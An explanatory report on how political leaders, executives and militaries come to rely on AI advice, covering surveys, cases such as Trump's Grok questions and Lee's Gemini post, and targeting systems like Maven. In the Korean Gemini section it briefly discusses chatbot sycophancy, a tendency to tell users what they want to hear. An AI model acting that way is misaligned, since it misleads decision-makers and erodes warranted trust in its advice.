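# How quickly senior decision-makers come to rely on AI advice

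## What does it mean for a leader to rely on an AI advisor?

An AI advisor is an AI system that someone asks what to do, or what would happen if they did it, while still making the decision themselves. It can be a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or software built for a single ministry or headquarters. The adoption lag is the time between when such a tool could usefully inform a decision and when decision-makers regularly rely on it. The length of this lag could matter a great deal for political leaders, heads of AI companies and military planners, since they can make mistakes by ignoring good advice as well as by following bad advice. Measuring the lag requires a clear definition of "rely", because everyday words such as "use" and "adoption" are too vague.

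In a hypothetical case, a trade minister plans to cut a rival state's banks off from the national payment system and wants to know whether the rival will retaliate within sixty days. The minister guesses that the probability is about 0.3. The ministry's AI system then estimates it at 0.8, with a halt to mineral exports as the most likely form of retaliation.

If a ministry has bought an AI system but nobody in the minister's office uses it, the minister only has access. Consultation means asking the system a question, such as whether a planned sanction will provoke retaliation, even if the minister then signs the order unchanged. Influence begins when the answer alters the decision, for example when the minister delays the order for three weeks so that importers can stockpile. The minister relies on the system regularly if every sanctions proposal goes through it and its answers routinely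 change the timing or the target. Delegation begins when the ministry adopts a rule that any sanction with a retaliation forecast below 0.3 goes out without review. The system is then no longer an advisor, because no person makes the decision in those cases.

Relying on an AI advisor means letting its advice change a decision. This is hard to observe because it depends on what the leader would have decided without the advice. General Atlantic, an American investment firm, has put a non-voting AI called Ada on its investment committee, and Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) reports that Ada agrees with the human members 80 to 90% of the time. The committee may have reached the same view unaided, so the agreement rate doesn't measure reliance. The 10 to 20% of cases where Ada and the members disagree are more informative.

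Reliance also differs from trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and cites earlier findings that people may accept a system's advice despite reservations about the system. A minister short of time, for example, could rely on an AI advisor while still having doubts about it.

### What surveys of "use" measure

Most published figures on AI use measure its early stages. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) gives two estimates for November 2025: about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work, while 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The larger figure measures access only loosely, since it includes people whose sole connection to AI is a colleague in another department who uses it.

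The wording of a survey question also affects how much AI use it measures. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. In November it asked whether they used AI in any business function, and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new question, not to a surge in real use.

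Surveys of senior people come closer to measuring consultation. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms and found that more than two thirds personally use AI in a typical working week, with an average of 1.5 hours across all respondents. Because this average measures time, an hour spent using AI to polish a speech counts the same as an hour spent using it to decide whether to close a plant.

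Capgemini, a consultancy, asked 500 top executives in August and September 2025 whether they use AI to support or inform strategic decisions. Of these, 17% said they do so actively, 42% said selectively, and 31% said they were experimenting. An executive who has a chatbot summarise a market report before a merger vote could truthfully report such use, so the figures don't show whether AI influenced the decisions.

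In the same survey, executives also said what they do when the AI contradicts their judgment, which is much closer to reliance. About 1% follow the AI and 16% override it. Another 56% go back to the AI to argue the point or rerun the analysis, and 27% take the disagreement to their team. Those last two groups make up 83% of the sample, and they could have ended up either following the AI or overriding it. The survey therefore gives a figure of 59% or 1%, depending on which stage the reader has in mind, and even the 1% is self-reported.

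### Three delays inside the adoption lag

The adoption lag ends when a leader regularly relies on the system. Its start is less clear, because a system may give useful answers about export dependence long before it gives useful answers about a rival leader's intentions. The time in between goes to some mix of getting the system, coming to trust it, and fitting it into the way decisions are made.

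Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, draw a similar line between an organisation that procures a tool, a professional who chooses to consult it consistently, and a professional who replaces a first judgment with its output. Their 16 interviews, with people from medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, contain examples of all three delays:

- Getting the system: one clinician described colleagues trying out a language model after their institution launched a secure version across the hospital.
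- Coming to trust it: interviewees in every field reported warmer views of AI as people gained experience with it. Several also worried about liability, and one mentioned judges who fear that a wrong AI-assisted ruling could hurt them in a later election.
- Fitting it in: doctors are used to getting second opinions through discussion, and many decision tools give a single recommendation with no chance to ask questions back. Interviewees were more positive about chatbots for this reason.

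None of the 16 people interviewed ran a government, a large company or a military command. The interviews are a good guide to the kinds of obstacle to look for, but not to how long each would delay a prime minister.

The delays can overlap, so the lag is usually shorter than their sum. Suppose a ministry needs 12 months to buy and clear a system, the minister needs 18 months of experience to trust it, and officials need 9 months to rewrite the procedure for sanctions. In sequence, these steps take 39 months. The lag could be 18 months if the minister has been trying a similar chatbot at home since the first day and officials redraft the procedure during the purchase. Any estimate of the lag therefore depends heavily on how much the delays overlap.

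### When reliance is justified

A short lag is good only if the advice deserves to be followed. Justified trust is reliance that matches how good the advice is on that kind of question. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines a related term, "appropriate reliance", as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. That standard is stricter, and probably too strict for a minister, who often can't tell when a particular answer is wrong. A more realistic goal is for the minister to know which subjects the system is good on, for example that it is good on trade flows and poor on palace politics.

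Researchers can measure reliance when the right answers are known. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. Among these cases, it defines over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person adopts, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that the person does not adopt.

Suppose a minister and the AI disagree on 20 questions, and the AI turns out to be right on 14 and wrong on 6. The minister switches to the AI's answer ten times, on 7 of the 14 and 3 of the 6. Under-reliance, the share of correct advice the minister rejected, is 7/14, and over-reliance, the share of wrong advice the minister accepted, is 3/6. Both are 50%, which is what tossing a coin would produce on average. A colleague who also switches ten times, but only where the AI is right, has an under-reliance of 4/14, or 29%, and an over-reliance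 of zero. A survey of how often leaders follow AI advice would show no difference between the two, because both switched ten times.

A person can have good reason to trust an AI tool for one kind of task and not another. One of Yu and colleagues' interviewees, who works in public health, uses spreadsheet formulas from an AI tool because a wrong formula visibly fails, but describes the tool's social media posts as intern-level work, not yet ready to publish.

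Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is better than the alternative. The standard military example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output in favor of their own wrong judgment. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says the crew did not seem to take the information in, and reported a descending military aircraft when the system showed a climbing civilian one. If that is right, the crew partly misread the machine rather than simply distrusting it, and preventing similar errors would require better training in reading the display as well as better reasons to believe it.

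Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people follow machine advice without checking it as carefully as its error rate warrants. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people were killed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of these incidents the Patriot was in a mode that left the final step to a human, who confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified target. Army guidance favoured the automatic mode, and training relied on rote drills. Operators who were formally taking the system's advice had in practice delegated the decision to it.

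Experiments have found both errors, sometimes in experts, and a leader has no easy way to know which one is nearer. What helps is a track record: a kept list of past advice or forecasts, scored against what happened. For forecasts stated as probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score. Take the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. If the rival state does retaliate, the forecast of 0.8 scores

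(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

If an event forecast at 0.8 does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who averages no better than that over a long list has added nothing to a 50–50 guess. One forecast proves very little, because even an advisor whose 0.8 forecasts come true exactly 80% of the time will score 0.64 on one in five of them.

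Advice can be hardest to grade when it changes a leader's decision. Suppose an AI advisor gives a 0.8 probability that a rival will retaliate if a minister imposes a sanction. If that forecast persuades the minister to drop the sanction, nobody learns whether the rival would have retaliated, so the forecast can't be scored.

### How advice reaches the three groups

Unlike the invented minister, who typed a question and read the answer, real political leaders mostly get their analysis through other people. The best-documented channel is the President's Daily Brief, the top-secret digest that US intelligence agencies prepare for the president each working day. According to a former briefer in The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*, CIA analysts write most of it and briefers carry it to a couple of dozen senior officials. The CIA's *President's Daily Brief Delivering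 Intelligence to Kennedy and Johnson* says that early editions reflected what the agency believed the president ought to see. An AI system's forecast could enter such a document as half a sentence in an analyst's draft. It would then influence the president, who might never know that the analyst had consulted an AI.

The brief's history also shows how much a leader's use of it depends on the people around them. David Priess, a former CIA officer, describes that history in Engelsberg Ideas' *The US President's daily dose of intelligence*. In June 1961 John F. Kennedy's military aide, tired of jargon-ridden reports, asked two CIA officers for something short enough to fold into a suit pocket. They produced a prototype overnight, and Kennedy was soon reading it. Kennedy's staff had kept Lyndon Johnson off the distribution list when he was vice president, and as president he did not warm to a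 product made for his predecessor. The CIA gave it a new format and name in December 1964. George Shultz, then running Richard Nixon's budget office, found nothing useful in the brief and told the CIA to stop sending it.

Company heads can consult AI directly, without going through staff. Capgemini reports that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, asks AI about market trends while planning, then has it compare his draft strategy with competitors' and give the draft a letter grade. Korn Ferry's *The CEO's Hidden Helper* describes chief executives quietly asking chatbots about acquisitions and staffing where they once asked their own executives. The article comes from a consultancy's magazine and relies on unnamed experts, so it is weak evidence of how common the habit is. But the habit is plausible, and it removes a colleague who might have said the answer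 was wrong.

US military planning has seven steps, according to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*: planning initiation, mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis and wargaming of them, comparison, approval, and the writing of the plan or order. Commanders own the process and are supposed to take part throughout, but planning teams develop the options. An AI system that helps draft or wargame those options can therefore shape a decision well before anyone approves it, above all by what it leaves out, because a commander can't choose a course of action that the staff has already dropped. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this staff system back 200 years to Napoleon and argues for replacing it with smaller, AI-enabled staffs, so adopting AI may require the military to reorganize its headquarters.

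### Why a delay of months matters

Most earlier decision aids changed slowly enough that a leader who took two years to accept one still got roughly the tool first offered. AI systems change too quickly for this to hold. If developers replace their models every six months and a ministry takes 18 months to approve one, the minister gets a model three generations old, with any faults since fixed in newer models.

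Opinions of a model also become outdated. The public health worker with the spreadsheet formulas once asked a model for vaccine analogies suited to different communities, and for Black Americans it offered one about a bulletproof vest. When the request was repeated recently, the model no longer did this. Someone who had stopped using it after the first attempt would still be judging it by behavior that had since changed. A leader who came to trust one model over a year of good answers may also extend that trust to a successor that nobody has tested on the same questions.

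As an AI advisor improves, people check its advice less, which creates a new risk. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review which found that people commit more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A minister who trusted the advisor too little in spring could trust it too much by winter, without having trusted it the right amount at any point in between.

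Leaders' habits are also changing quickly. Among the British executives in Yotzov and colleagues' data, the share who never use AI at work fell from 45% to 25% between early 2025 and the following winter. Research is slower. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin surveyed their West Point cadets in May 2025, and their paper is dated May 2026. A finding about how far people trust AI advice may therefore concern a model they no longer use.

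## How much do political leaders and company executives already ask AI for advice?

At least three heads of government have asked a chatbot about matters of state since 2025, and most executives of very large companies report using AI somewhere in their strategic work. Cases where the AI's answer changed a decision are much harder to find.

### Political leaders

In December 2025, Elon Musk visited US president Donald Trump in the Oval Office, and Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok replied that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. Trump ordered the capture the following month, and people celebrated in the streets. TIME magazine's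 account of the meeting, published in October 2026 and quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), relies on an official who was present.

Nothing published so far shows that Trump ordered Maduro's capture based on Grok's advice, a possibility raised in Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026). An AFP report in The Korea Times, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), states that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked Grok, so he may have been leaning towards a capture anyway. More information could come out, since two senior House Democrats have demanded that he preserve his chatbot records (Cortellessa, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, 2026).

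The episode seems to have changed Trump's opinion of Grok, and officials said he came away thinking it was ingenious. But the forecast was easy to get right, because "many" is vague and, in a country of more than 25 million people, some crowds would celebrate the fall of almost any unpopular ruler. The answer, as TIME reported it, also left out harder questions, such as who would govern next. Trump himself has said little about this. In September 2026, when reporters on Air Force One asked about his own use of AI, he confirmed that he uses it but declined to say how (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*).

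On 21 October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, replied to his opponents by posting an answer from Google's chatbot on X under the title "I asked Gemini". They had objected to the heads of the Prosecution Service and the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attending Cabinet meetings, because they feared for the independence of investigations. Gemini's answer reads more like partisan argument than legal analysis. It called the objection sophistry and an unconstitutional stretch that denied Article 11 of the Government Organization Act, according to the Korean newspaper report *李대통령 "중수청장 국무회의 배석불가는 억지"…AI답변 공개* (임, 2026).

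Lee's office said the next day that he had used the chatbot to check the law, not to ask how to govern. It added that he had already made the same argument in public at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October (박, 2026, *靑 "대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐*). The date is better evidence than the denial, because a president's office would probably deny relying on a chatbot either way. Lee took his position eight days before he published the chatbot's answer supporting it. Unless he had also asked Gemini earlier, he used it to win an argument, and it did not change any decision.

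Opposition politicians then also shared Gemini answers that supported their side, and the quarrel spread to Lee's suspended criminal trials, according to *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026). Na Kyung-won, a member of the main opposition party, got a Gemini answer that Lee's reasoning could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get the answer he wanted.

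She may be right. AI systems are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and a question that calls the other side unreasonable shows which answer the user wants. But Han also cites two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, who note that chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so the two politicians might have received conflicting answers even without slanted wording. To find out, someone would have to ask Gemini each version of the question several times. A leader who asks only once, in their own words, learns very little about how easily the answer could change.

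Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he quite often uses ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for a second opinion (Min, 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). He gave the examples of asking what others have done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. The second question is sensible because it asks for disagreement from a system prone to sycophancy. Critics replied that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. His press secretary called the chatbots a sounding board and dismissed worries about security.

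Kristersson did not name a decision that AI advice had changed. Still, the advice is more likely to have influenced him than to have influenced Lee, because he sought a second opinion before deciding, when he could still act on it. Lee was defending a position he had already announced, which left him little room to change his mind.

The most detailed record concerns Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary at the time. New Scientist magazine obtained some of his exchanges with ChatGPT under freedom of information law, and The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* describes them. Kyle asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, how to define terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion", and which podcasts would reach a wide audience suited to his job. For podcasts, ChatGPT suggested *The Infinite Monkey Cage* and *The Naked Scientists*.

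Only the question about small businesses concerned policy. ChatGPT listed limited awareness, regulatory and ethical concerns, and a lack of government or institutional support, and said many firms did not know about existing government programmes or found them hard to navigate. A minister could reasonably respond by advertising the programmes better, but the published exchanges don't show whether Kyle acted on the answer. The government said ChatGPT did not replace the comprehensive advice he received from officials. His full history might settle the matter, but his department withheld it from another requester in February 2025 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025).

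Kyle had called ChatGPT a very good tutor for things that are hard to understand in depth. It appeals because a technology secretary can ask it what "quantum" means without revealing to his officials that he doesn't know.

Staff also consult chatbots on a leader's behalf. On 13 November 2026, a train passenger photographed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, using ChatGPT, and the Mail on Sunday published the pictures. *No 10 says PM writes 'most of his own speeches'* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the aide wanted to make Burnham's speech to the Welsh Labour conference "a little more emotive". A Downing Street spokesperson replied that Burnham writes most of his own speeches and that the aide had sought feedback on a finished draft (New Vision, *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work*, 2026). The government also said that the speech he gave included none of ChatGPT's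 suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026), though its statement did not say who wrote the draft.

The tone of a party speech is a minor matter, but an aide could ask AI about the content of a policy in the same way.

Legislators have been more open about using AI. Han reports that Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator from Alabama, told The Washington Post that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, defended her staff's use of AI after a summary attached to a defence bill amendment accidentally included text from Anthropic's Claude. Min adds two European examples. Graham Leadbitter, a Scottish MP, uses AI to write speeches, and says he chooses the subject and evidence and checks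 the result. Olle Thorell, a member of Sweden's parliament, used ChatGPT to write 180 questions to ministers, whose staff had to answer them by a deadline.

Most of this use is for learning and drafting, which can shape a politician's views even if nobody asks the system what to do. None of the cases clearly shows that AI influenced a politician rather than only being consulted.

| Case | Stage the evidence supports | What would place it higher |
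|---|---|---|
| Trump, Grok, December 2025 | Consultation | Proof that the order, its timing or its preparation changed after the conversation |
| Lee, Gemini, October 2026 | Consultation, in support of a public position | An earlier exchange with Gemini, before 13 October |
| Kristersson, ChatGPT and LeChat, 2025 | Repeated consultation | A named decision that came out differently |
| Kyle, ChatGPT, 2025 | Repeated consultation | A policy that followed from an answer |
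| Burnham's aide, ChatGPT, November 2026 | Consultation by staff | ChatGPT's suggestions in the delivered speech |
| Tuberville, ChatGPT, 2026 | Consultation, for background | A vote or amendment that changed as a result |
| Luna's staff, Claude, 2026 | Drafting, with no known advice | A change in what the amendment did |

These cases are a poor sample of how leaders use AI. The public knows about them because an official talked to a magazine, a passenger had a camera, a journalist filed a request, someone left in a paragraph they should have deleted, or the politician chose to speak. Other leaders' quiet use would stay unknown, so the true number is probably higher. Accounts of AI's influence are also unreliable, because opponents have reason to exaggerate a chatbot's role and the leader's office has reason to play it down.

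### What the executive surveys asked

Executives have also been surveyed, and the most striking figures come from SAP, a German business software company. In December 2024, Wakefield Research conducted an online poll, sponsored by SAP, of 300 senior executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025) reports that 44% said they would override a decision they had already planned if AI insights pointed the other way, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf.

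The most quoted figure is that 74% of executives have more confidence in AI's advice than in advice from people they know, but the documents differ on who those people are. In the press release, they are "family and friends". In SAP's infographic, *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), they are colleagues and friends, and the advice is specifically about business. In *AI's rise to the C-suite*, an article by Coyle, SAP's chief AI officer for the Americas, they are "friends or colleagues".

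The meaning of the number depends heavily on whose advice the executives were comparing with AI's. An executive's brother-in-law probably knows nothing about the company's supply contracts, so preferring a chatbot's view of them to his wouldn't show much trust in AI. It would be remarkable to prefer the chatbot's view to that of the colleague who negotiated the contracts. SAP's release and infographic don't include the survey question, so readers can't tell which comparison the executives had in mind.

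The 44% figure has a similar problem. The press release describes executives who would override their own plan after seeing the AI's output, which would be reliance, while the infographic describes executives who would trust generative AI to override the plan, which is closer to delegation. Both versions are hypothetical, so an executive could truthfully say yes without ever having changed a plan because of an AI system.

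SAP's stated precision is also wrong for a simple random sample of this size. The infographic gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. For 300 people and a result near 50%, the usual formula gives

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 points. A margin of 3.1 points would take about 1,000 respondents. Neither figure covers the bigger worry, which is that executives who like AI may be more willing to answer an emailed survey about it.

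The result also depends on who was in the sample. Shein (2025), in *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice?*, reports that 85% of the board members in the survey favoured AI's advice, against 58% of the other executives. If p is the share of respondents who sit on a board, the overall figure of 74% requires

0.85p + 0.58(1 − p) = 0.74,

so p is about 0.59. Roughly three in five respondents were board members, assuming SAP did not reweight the answers. With a quarter of the sample on boards, the same answers would have produced a headline of about 65%.

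SAP has a commercial interest in the survey. Its press release moves from the results to the need for reliable business data, then recommends SAP Business Data Cloud for this. The answers may still be true, but SAP's interest is a reason to give little weight to a striking number with unclear wording.

Capgemini's survey is more careful, and it found that only 1% of executives follow AI when it contradicts them. This is far below SAP's 44%, mostly because SAP asked what executives might do, while Capgemini asked how they tend to respond. An executive who would drop a plan if the AI's case were strong enough, but who would normally talk it over first, counts towards both SAP's 44% and Capgemini's other 99%.

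The two surveys also differ on which executives trust AI most. SAP found the greatest enthusiasm among board members, while in Capgemini's sample, chief executives, finance chiefs and operations chiefs expressed the least trust. The questions differ too much for either result to refute the other, but together they make it unsafe to claim that trust rises with seniority.

Capgemini's figures on use also somewhat overstate how many executives ask AI for advice. Its definition of AI includes older machine learning, so an executive could count as a user without ever having asked a chatbot anything. Its own example is a finance chief who watches a dashboard that predicts quarterly earnings. Only 29% of the executives said AI's main role in their decision-making was to augment or challenge their strategic thinking. Most of the others used it mainly for research and analysis, or for emails, meeting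 notes and documents.

The respondents expect that 29% to reach 78% within three years, but most of them have not yet tried what they are forecasting, and the consultancy that published the forecast sells help with AI. The sample also covers only organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue, so the head of a 200-person manufacturer might use AI much more or much less than these executives do.

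Summaries also tend to overstate figures like these. Among the 100 chief executives in Capgemini's sample, 17% used AI actively in strategic decisions, 37% used it selectively and 41% were experimenting with it but had not put it into practice. Poland Insight's *AI Is Quietly Reshaping How Top Executives Make Decisions* describes this last group as the 41% of CEOs who "use AI in decision-making", so anyone who read only that summary would think they had already adopted it.

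The individual stories in Capgemini's report show more about what executives ask. Juho, who chairs the board of a private Finnish company, used ChatGPT during board meetings to test assumptions and produce alternatives to management's proposals. This could matter because a board normally chooses among the options management brings. Tracey Franklin, an executive at the drug company Moderna, built personality profiles of the company's executive committee in a custom version of ChatGPT, and uses them to rehearse how the group might react to her recommendations. Both are using an AI advisor in the full sense, but Capgemini gives no example of a proposal that Juho's board rejected or that Franklin rewrote as a result.

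Overall, the surveys support widespread consultation among executives of very large companies, and probably some influence, though they can't show how much.

### Heads of AI companies

The people who run AI companies should be the fastest to adopt AI, because they can use models before the public does, know their weaknesses, and don't have to wait for a purchasing department. However, the evidence about them is very limited.

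Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has talked about how he uses ChatGPT. In an interview early in 2023 he singled out its ability to summarise long articles and email threads, according to Fortune (2023). Almost three years later he told a television audience how much he had relied on it as a new parent, a remark that TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* repeats. Parenting tips may well change what a parent does, but neither remark shows whether Altman asks a model when to release a product, how much computing power to buy or how to handle a regulator.

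Besides Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who has AI grade his draft strategies, Coyle mentions SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, who uses generative AI to preview quarterly results and understand the company's performance. Klein's example involves analyzing company figures rather than making a specific decision. Both men's companies sell AI products, so these stories also serve as advertising.

Figures on how heavily AI companies' staff use their own models don't measure how much leaders ask AI for advice. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its researchers use AI a great deal, but a researcher who gives an agent a coding task can run the code to see whether it works. A chief executive who asks whether to delay a model by three months has no such test, and may never learn how the other choice would have turned out. Heavy use by staff probably makes the chief executive more likely to ask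 too, because the tools are at hand and colleagues trust them, but it is not evidence that the chief executive's strategy has changed.

It is not known how far political leaders and company executives have come to rely on AI advice. They certainly have access to AI, and there are documented cases of some consulting it personally. A chief executive who relied on a model for strategy would also have reasons to keep quiet about it, because competitors would like to know the advice.

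### Informal use and official adoption

Governments have also officially adopted AI, but mostly to help staff with routine work, not to advise leaders. The European Commission introduced its own tool, GPT@EC, in 2024 to help staff draft and summarise documents. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to offer ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce for a year for $1. Min's account of both schemes describes routine work, such as a pilot in Pennsylvania where public servants reportedly saved about 95 minutes a day.

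The difference is clearest in Britain. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a taskforce in July 2026 whose chair reports directly to the prime minister. The taskforce is to direct the government's AI strategy, promote growth and spread AI through public services. The announcement does not mention an AI advisor for ministers. Yet Kyle was consulting ChatGPT as a cabinet minister by January 2025, and the aide on the train was apparently using an ordinary chatbot app four months after the announcement.

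Companies have a similar gap between using AI and managing its use. Most executives Capgemini surveyed used AI in strategic decisions, but only 34% worked in organisations with clear rules on governance and accountability for it, and 22% in organisations with training programmes and dedicated support. Executives also use AI more in private than in groups, with just 7% using it actively in all group meetings. Only 11% publicise AI's role in business decisions or plan to. Capgemini also cites an SAP study in which 54% of senior leaders admitted to hiding their AI habits.

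Some companies, mostly investors, have officially adopted an AI advisor at board level. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board, and the investment company MGX introduced a similar observer, Ain, in 2025. These roles show only that the AI has access to the board, and perhaps that the board consults it. Juho's unofficial use of ChatGPT may well have affected more decisions than either observer.

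Informal use can shorten the adoption lag, but it is a bad way to learn how much trust in AI advice is justified. When leaders ask in private, people seldom record the forecasts and score them later, so the leaders remember the occasional striking success, like Grok's answer about Venezuela.

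## How do militaries and intelligence agencies use AI advice today?

The US military relies on AI to find and rank targets, and did so on a large scale in the war with Iran that began in late February 2026. Intelligence agencies use AI mostly to sift information and draft text. There is much less public evidence of generals asking AI about strategy, such as whether an enemy would respond to a blockade by attacking tankers.

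### From sensor data to a recommendation

A military decision-support system is software that combines information about a conflict and suggests options, which a person can accept or reject. According to Kahn and colleagues, current systems can help staff identify friendly and enemy forces, route units, allocate supplies, decide which casualties to treat first and generate possible courses of action. Most are still in development, but militaries have begun to use some.

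Targeting is the best-documented use. Suppose an enemy has parked a missile launcher beside a road. A typical system would handle it roughly like this:

1. Satellites, drones and listening posts collect images and signals, and the software brings them together.
2. An image-recognition model marks a shape in one photograph as a probable launcher.
3. The system compares the location with what military databases hold about the site, and puts a dot on a shared map.
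4. An officer clicks on the dot, gets the coordinates and sees which units could hit the launcher, and with which weapons.
5. The commander approves the strike, rejects it or asks for another look. If the commander approves, the system sends the target to the unit that will fire.

Staff can do all of this by hand, but Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a description of the manual process as riddled with inefficiencies and chances for error. The software removes some of those errors but can hide others. By the fifth step the commander sees a dot and a recommendation, and a seven-year-old database entry may look the same as one from yesterday.

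Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield sensor data and recommend actions. Israel used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports said that Lavender's operators had only seconds to judge each recommendation, but Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important human decision was setting that level before any particular strike, because accepting 90% confidence instead of 95%, for example, would affect hundreds of later recommendations.

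### Nine years of Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyze drone footage with AI. Google worked on it quietly until March 2018, when Gizmodo revealed the company's role, outraging some employees, according to a history of the project on sdquebec.ca. Google did not renew its contract. The project's head, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, then took his idea to the software company Palantir. According to an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, he wanted a kind of Google Earth for war, with white dots that an officer could click to get a target's coordinates. The result was the Maven Smart System.

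Maven also had a sponsor (a senior person who uses a tool and makes subordinates use it) in General Michael Kurilla. In 2020 Kurilla, who led the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, told his staff he wanted the first "AI-enabled corps". That year the corps began an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers used AI to pick out possible targets and pass them digitally to a shooter, as MeriTalk (2024) reports. By August 2024 they could pass on a target in under a minute, according to the military technology site C4ISRNET.

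The most quoted figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the corps. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had needed more than 2,000. The US-based Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says the corps did this in exercises, not in combat. The 2003 cell also had older computers, sensors and radios, so AI can't account for the whole difference. The comparison doesn't show how often either group picked the wrong target.

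Kahn and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. This may be the staffing figure in another form, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100, so it would be unwise to count it as separate evidence.

The corps's longer-term goal was for Maven and its soldiers to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people worked at that rate, the staff time available for each decision would be

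20 × 3,600 seconds / 1,000 = 72 seconds.

That may be enough to confirm that an object is a tank, but it is very little for finding out whether a building has changed hands.

Kurilla later led US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, and brought parts of Maven with him. The command continued to rely on Maven after he left, and used it extensively against Iran in 2026. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that this helped the US attack thousands of targets in a short time.

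Counting from 2017, the system took about nine years to reach large-scale use in a war. But the first version only analyzed drone video, so 2020, when the corps began practicing the whole process, is a fairer starting point. Measured from then, the adoption lag was between five and six years, or about four if we count Central Command's use of parts of the system, which had begun by August 2024.

The language model inside Maven spread faster than Maven had. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude to the public in March 2023, and less than three years later the military was using it within Maven to suggest targets in Iran. Palantir's Maven system already had trained users, connections to military data and a place in commanders' routine, so Claude could skip much of the delay that Maven had faced. Claude also became hard to give up. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic,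 Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's tools in the attack on Iran within hours of Trump declaring that the government would stop using them.

### Campaign plans and wargames

AI advice on strategy is at an earlier stage. In 2023 an analyst at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, said that training AI on military doctrine and intelligence to produce operational plans was an "active area of experimentation". The experts in Breaking Defense's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023) thought that generative AI should write battle plans but not execute them. In January 2026 defense secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy for an "AI-first" military. The strategy includes AI decision support for everything from campaign planning to the final steps of a strike, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*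 (Schuler, 2026).

The strategy is evidence of ambition and perhaps funding, but it doesn't show that anyone relies on AI advice. Public accounts don't establish how often senior officers use AI in wargames, or whether a commander has ever changed a campaign plan because of it. Much of this work is secret, so actual use could be well beyond what outsiders can see.

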